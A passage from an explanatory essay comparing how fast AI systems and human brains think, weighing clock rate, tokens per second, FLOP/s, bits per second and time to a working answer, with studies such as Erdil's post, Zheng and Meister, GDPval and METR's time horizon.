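times faster than a brain. Their claim is about what a machine could do if it had human-quality software. Other people make the same comparison to show that existing AI systems already think many orders of magnitude faster than we do.

### Twenty-eight million ticks per token

In the LessWrong post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil (2024) objected that a chip does nothing useful in one tick. Language models mostly multiply large tables of numbers. On an A100 chip, even a small one of these multiplications takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 ticks. A multiplication large enough to keep most of the chip's arithmetic units busy takes about 100 microseconds.

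A typical large model in 2024 had about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that had to happen one after the other. Each token therefore took at least

100 × 2 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds,

so the model could write at most 50 tokens per second. The chip's clock ticks about 28 million times during those 20 milliseconds. Erdil thought that 50 tokens per second was not far from human reading speed, which is too generous to us. It is about 37 words per second, and most people read about four.

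Fifty tokens per second is also not a hard limit, because it assumes that the operator wants to keep the chip busy. If every multiplication took only the minimum 4.5 microseconds, the limit would be about 1,100 tokens per second, although memory bandwidth usually limits the speed before that.

One commenter on Erdil's post replied that the same objection applies to neurons, since a single spike doesn't complete a useful thought either. This is a fair point, because if we measure the chip's steps by useful work, we should measure the brain's the same way.

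### The brain's hundred steps

Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made such a count in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982) and found the limit of about a hundred sequential steps that Yudkowsky later used. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, yet people can recognise a picture or understand a word in a few hundred milliseconds. AI programs of the time often needed millions of steps.

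A brain that takes a hundred steps in half a second takes 200 steps per second. Erdil's language model does 200 multiplications in sequence for each token and writes 50 tokens per second, so it takes 10,000 steps per second. The two kinds of step are roughly comparable because both combine many inputs at once. By this count, the model is about 50 times faster than a brain, a large advantage but far less than ten million times.

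### Machines nobody has built

Another commenter on Erdil's post argued that much faster machines are possible. Existing chips reuse the same circuits for different parts of a model. If each of a model's 175 billion parameters had its own multiplying circuit, all of a layer's multiplications could happen at once. The commenter estimated that such a machine could run a million times faster than a brain. It would need about 310,000 times as many multiplying circuits as one H100 chip has.

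Erdil replied that a machine with enough circuits for a brain would be so large that signals would take too long to cross it. If it were a kilometre across, even light could cross it only 300,000 times a second. The commenter answered that engineers could split it into thousands of smaller chips, each with its own clock, and join them with optical links. Such a machine might be possible, but we can't infer from a hypothetical design how fast current AI thinks.

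People had a similar argument online in 2025 over Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 10,000. One critic said 1,000 transistor operations were far too few to replace a spike, and the true number might be in the billions. A defender replied that the figure should count successive ticks, however many transistors switch during each one. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about 20,000 transistors, but they mostly work at the same time, so the multiplication might take only eight ticks.

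The defender's reply works for a single neuron with its own circuit. But the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, and a chip that simulates many of them in turn loses most of its speed advantage. Achieving the factor of 10,000 therefore requires a very large amount of hardware as well as fast transistors.

The same defender also argued from power use. In a comment on Erdil's post, he estimated that a processor uses about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and a brain about 0.01. Engineers usually use extra power to run the clock faster, while the brain has stayed slow, so he argued that anyone who managed to run the brain's methods on chips could probably run them much faster. One participant in the 2025 discussion, who had called it "utterly false" that AI's thinking would speed up drastically, withdrew the objection because of this argument. Another thought the withdrawal was a mistake.

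The argument about power gives a good reason to expect faster machines, but it is weaker support for any particular estimate of how many times faster they will be, because chips use power less efficiently than brains. An H100 uses 700 watts to reach a peak rate about equal to Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, which runs on 20 watts.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measured people's speed from their behavior, based on how many possible actions they choose between in a given time. For example, a choice between four equally likely actions counts as two bits.

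An expert typist copies English text at about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit of information on average, which makes the typist's rate about 10 bits per second. This rate doesn't include how hard the typist presses each key, because that doesn't change the text.

A typist's fingers might be what limits the speed, so Zheng and Meister also looked at memory competitions, in which people take in information before they have to act on it:

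| Task | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits ÷ 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits ÷ 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising a string of ones and zeros | 1,467 bits ÷ 300 seconds | 4.9 |

The cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, which gives 65 bits, and the cards have roughly 2²²⁶ possible orders, which gives 226 bits. These results are from champions, and most people would be slower.

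"About 10 bits per second" is a loose summary, since Zheng and Meister also list 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech and up to 50 for recognising objects. But even 50 is tiny compared with the 1.6 billion or so bits per second that the eye's light-sensitive cells can together transmit.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times in 2024 that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that we use to stand, walk and recover when we trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, in Nature Neuroscience in 2025.

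Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the figure as a measure of high-level choices. Someone solving a Rubik's cube chooses a turn a few times a second. Each turn also requires precise finger control and constant correction by touch and sight, but these add to the total only if they change which turn the person makes. Jiang adds that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans that never appears in behaviour, and that nobody has measured how large it is.

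A more basic difficulty with comparing thinking speeds is that bits per second measure how quickly someone makes choices, and hard thinking often produces very few choices. A chess player who spends three minutes picking one of 32 possible moves produces 5 bits, at a rate of about 0.03 bits per second. The same player copying out a newspaper would score hundreds of times higher.

Zheng and Meister expected machines to reach "kilobits/s". If a token is about four characters long and each character carries one bit, a model that writes 50 tokens per second already produces about 200 bits per second, twenty times the typist's rate. At 250 tokens per second, it would reach a kilobit per second, though this rate doesn't measure the quality of the text.

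### One bug, four measures

Suppose that a programmer and a language model have to fix the same bug, and that an automatic test shows whether a fix works. The programmer takes an hour. The model is the one with 70 billion parameters from earlier, serving a single user on an H100 with enough memory. It writes 24 tokens per second and uses 10,000 tokens for each attempt, and one attempt in 20 succeeds. If it makes one attempt after another, it needs 20 on average, which takes

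20 × 10,000 tokens ÷ 24 tokens per second ≈ 8,300 seconds,

or about 2 hours 19 minutes. We can now compare the two by clock rate, tokens per second, FLOP/s and the time to an equally good answer:

| Measure | Programmer | Model | Which is faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | About 100 spikes per second | 1.755 billion ticks per second | Model, 18 million times |
| Tokens per second | 2.7 (at an expert's typing speed) | 24 | Model, 9 times |
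| FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's estimate) | 3.35 × 10¹² in use | Programmer, 300 times |
| Time to a working fix | 1 hour | 2 hours 19 minutes | Programmer, 2.3 times |

The model is faster by the first two measures, and the programmer is faster by the last two. If half of the model's attempts succeeded instead of one in 20, it would need 14 minutes on average and would easily beat the programmer, but the first three rows would stay the same because they don't depend on whether the fix works.

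Running copies of the model in parallel would also help. With 20 copies on 20 chips, there is a 64% chance that at least one has a working fix after seven minutes, though each copy still runs at the same speed.

Erdil preferred measures of throughput, such as FLOP/s, because they partly reflect the quality of the output. A larger model does more arithmetic per token and usually produces better text. GPT-4 took longer per token than GPT-3.5, but Erdil thought it fair to say that GPT-4 thought faster on difficult tasks.

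He also calculated that a brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to run the best language models of 2024 at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. But nobody can run a language model on their brain and, as one commenter objected, nobody can do arithmetic at that rate either. FLOP/s is therefore a poor measure of how fast a person thinks, though it is useful for comparing two computers running similar models.

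### When one side can't solve the task

People usually care about how long each side takes to reach an equally good answer, but that comparison is possible only if both can reach one. A commenter on Erdil's post described a system that can't solve a problem as "neither faster nor slower". As the model's chance of fixing the bug approaches zero, its average time grows without limit, and at zero there is no average time to compare with the programmer's hour.

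We often can't tell whether a system is slow or unable to solve a problem. Epoch AI's two models failed to match the human training method within their budget, but a slow thinker would also fail if the experiment ended too soon.

OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, after mathematicians had worked on it for decades without success. The agents solved it first, but we can't calculate how many times faster they were, because we don't know how long people would have needed without AI.

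Comparing only tasks that both people and machines can do avoids this problem, but it tends to favour machines. Another commenter claimed that whenever AI has managed to do a task, it has done it far faster than people. Erdil replied that this was close to a tautology, because people tend not to say that AI can do a task until it beats the best humans. He gave chess in 1997 as a counterexample, arguing that a program on an ordinary computer could then have matched the best humans if it had much more time per move than they did.

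Someone else doubted this, arguing that a human who also had more time would have improved more than the program. But Erdil's claim compared a slow program with a human at normal speed, so the objection doesn't address it. Such slow machines are easy to overlook because they don't stay slow for long. If computers double in speed every two years, a program that is a hundred times too slow catches up in about 13 years.

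### Current speeds on the same work

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run gives a rough idea of how fast recent AI agents write. If all 10,000 agents were working throughout the 88 hours, the 130 billion tokens they wrote come to an average for each agent of

130 × 10⁹ ÷ (10,000 × 88 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 41 tokens per second.

The average includes any time agents spent waiting for tools or messages, so they must have written faster than that when they weren't waiting. Still, the average is close to Erdil's figure from 2024, although these agents could do mathematics far beyond any model of that year. Much of the progress since then seems to be in how much a model achieves with each token.

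Some chips run language models much faster. *llms can be faster*, a comment on Gwern Branwen's website, recommends trying low-latency chips, such as Groq's, to get a sense of a mind that is fast but not especially clever. Cerebras, another maker of such chips, reported in November 2024 that it had run Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model at 969 tokens per second, about 360 times as fast as an expert typist.

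Studies of whole tasks also find that AI is usually faster, though how much faster depends on the work. In 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a collection of tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or an engineering design. Experienced professionals took about seven hours per task on average. OpenAI found that leading models finished about 100 times faster. Expert judges rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of cases. The factor of 100 didn't include the time people would need to check the results and redo the bad ones.

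In 2024 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, compared AI agents with human experts on seven problems in AI research engineering. When both had two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

The agents in METR's experiment could write and test a solution more than ten times faster than the experts, so they produced something useful early. After that, the experts gained more from extra time. No single ratio describes the difference in speed, because it depended on how good a solution had to be. Agents have improved a lot since 2024, so the experts would probably overtake them later now, if they still did on those problems.

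AI systems are often tens or hundreds of times faster than people at routine work that both can do well. Counting steps in sequence gives a similar result, a factor of roughly 50, but the agreement may be partly luck, since a person at work also reads, types and takes breaks.

### METR's time horizon

METR also publishes a figure called the time horizon, which is easy to mistake for a measure of AI speed. METR first records how long skilled people take to do a range of tasks, mostly in software. It then has an AI system attempt the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

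In March 2025, for example, METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes, meaning that the model had a roughly even chance of completing a task that took a person 50 minutes. Its horizon would have been the same whether it finished in five minutes or five hours.

The time horizon measures capability, using human working time as a scale of difficulty. Slowing a model down a hundredfold therefore leaves its horizon unchanged, provided the test allows it enough time, and a slow thinker with human abilities would do as well as we do. Reading a horizon of eight hours as "the AI can work for eight hours" confuses a task's difficulty with the time the AI spends on it.

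The scale isn't perfect, because tasks can take people a long time for different reasons. Copying data between hundreds of files and finding one subtle mistake might each take someone a day, but a model might do the first easily and be unable to do the second.

### Choosing a comparison

Clock rate is mainly useful to people who design chips or want to know how fast future machines might become. A user's waiting time depends on both tokens per second and the number of tokens the model writes before it answers. A model that writes twice as fast but uses ten times as many tokens takes five times as long to answer.

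FLOP/s is better suited to questions about how much AI work a company or a country could do in total. Erdil multiplied an estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain by eight billion people to get 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. He suggested that AI would be thinking faster than humanity in an important sense once all AI systems together did far more arithmetic per second than that. This comparison depends on the brain estimate, which could be a hundred times too high or too low. It also assumes that a FLOP in a machine is worth about as much as a FLOP in the brain estimate.

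A commenter replied that faster thinking in sequence speeds up history, but higher total throughput doesn't straightforwardly do so. If each idea depends on the one before, a million slow researchers may take as long as one. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, parallel work replaced a lot of sequential work, but nobody yet knows how much research can be divided this way.

The best way to decide whether to give a job to a person or a machine is to measure how long each takes to produce work of the required quality, including time for checking and correction. If the machine can't do the job at all, its speed is irrelevant, and a measure of capability such as METR's time horizon is more useful.
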